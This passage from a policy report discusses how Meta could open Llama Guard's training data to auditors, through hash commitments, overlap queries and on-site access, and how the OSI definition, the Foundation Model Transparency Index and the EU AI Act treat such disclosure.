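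Meta could also show readers that it had not picked its best rows for the sample. It would first publish a hash of every complete row, including the labels. Each row would need a random string added before hashing, so that nobody could guess its contents from the hash. An outsider would then pick rows at random, and Meta would reveal them along with their random strings. If Meta had changed a label in the meantime, the hash would no longer match.

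This procedure wouldn't prove that Meta had trained Llama Guard on the listed rows. An auditor with access to all the rows could check by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B in the same way and comparing the result with Llama Guard. This should take little compute for the first version, because Meta trained it for only 500 steps on one machine.

#### Overlap queries and outside auditors

A query service could find paraphrases that hashes miss, because it would have access to the text. Researchers would submit a test set, and the service would report how many prompts had exact or close matches in the training data. Reporting only totals would not fully protect individual training examples. Someone could submit the same 200 prompts twice with one prompt changed, and the difference between the totals might reveal whether the changed prompt was in the data. Meta could limit repeated queries or add a little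 random noise to the totals.

Researchers also want to compare a classifier's scores on prompts that match its training data with its scores on prompts that don't. They could submit the test labels and the classifier's verdicts along with the prompts, and the service could return one score for each group without revealing which prompts matched.

Casper and colleagues describe a more flexible arrangement, in which auditors write tests using mock versions of the model and data, then submit the tests for the developer to run on the real model and data. With 100 invented rows in the right format, a researcher could write a program that calculates kappa or counts safe questions about medication. Meta would run it on the real rows and return only the numbers.

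It could also let auditors read the rows on its premises under a confidentiality agreement. Casper and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 experts to inspect nuclear facilities on site, and that financial auditors see confidential records under professional standards and independence rules. They argue that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because AI companies regularly try to hire each other's researchers. But they acknowledge that, without legal backing, developers may find it harder to enforce rules on auditors than on employees. They want audits to disclose the access and methods used, because readers can't properly interpret the results without these details.

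There is some disagreement about how much access auditors need. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that they need at least black-box access, which lets them submit inputs and see the outputs. This access provides evidence about how the system behaves, with fewer risks than deeper access. It is harder to determine when an auditor needs more.

Llama Guard's weights are public, so everyone already has more than black-box access to it. But Casper and colleagues say that auditors can't evaluate the training data even with full access to the weights. An auditor can run Llama Guard to measure how often it blocks nurses' questions about overdoses, but usually needs the training examples to explain why.

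### What outside standards ask for

#### The definition of open source AI

Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires developers to share enough information about their training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but they don't have to publish every row. They must describe all the training data, including data they can't share, and explain how they selected, labelled and filtered it. They must also release the training code and the weights under approved terms, and list where others can get any data that is public or for sale. These requirements apply even to releases of weights alone.

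The Open Source Initiative says in its FAQ that developers must share data that is free to copy and redistribute. For data they can't share for an explainable reason, such as personal information, a detailed description is enough. Commercial value alone doesn't seem to qualify as such a reason, since the FAQ lists "all legally shareable data" among the things people need to modify a system. The organisation reports that some people want full access to all training data for transparency and reproducibility, but replies that requiring this would confine open source AI to a tiny niche and exclude fields such as medicine.

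Llama Guard does not meet the definition because Meta has not fully described the labelling for any version or listed the public prompts it used. Llama 2, the base of the first version, also failed when volunteers tested the definition on existing models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases provided the data information the definition requires. However, Ai2's OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia passed the volunteers' test, so compliance is possible.

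#### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Meta's fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Some of the drop may be because the 2025 edition introduced new indicators and made several stricter.

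The index assessed Meta on Llama 4, not Llama Guard, but many of its questions about data apply to both. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gives Meta credit for five of the 20 indicators on training data. Meta scores zero on the sources of new human-made data, the instructions for the people who made it, the sources of synthetic data, and outside access to the data. Meta's descriptions of Llama Guard's data have similar gaps. The index's makers may still give a developer credit for outside access if it justifies withholding narrow parts of the data.

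Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Meta's statement about Llama Guard 2 and BeaverTails is therefore more than companies usually provide for their main models, even though it gives no figure for the overlap.

A company can score high on the index without publishing its guard data. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, but has not released the training data for its guard model, Granite Guardian.

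#### The European Union's training summaries

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the minimum content of this summary. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* explains that open source models are not exempt. A company that significantly modifies an existing model, for example by fine-tuning it, has to report only the data it used for the modification. The template also requires the original model's name and a link to its summary, if there is one.

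A fine-tuned guard classifier probably falls outside this duty. The Act describes general-purpose models as able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, while Meta trained Llama Guard for one task. Llama Guard is still a language model that can continue any text, as Inan and colleagues point out. That ability doesn't show that it can do many tasks well, though someone could argue that it makes the model general-purpose.

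Even if the duty did apply, Meta would only have to fill in the form with general information about the training data, not release the data itself. Meta could name Anthropic's dataset as a source without revealing which prompts it used or how it labelled them.
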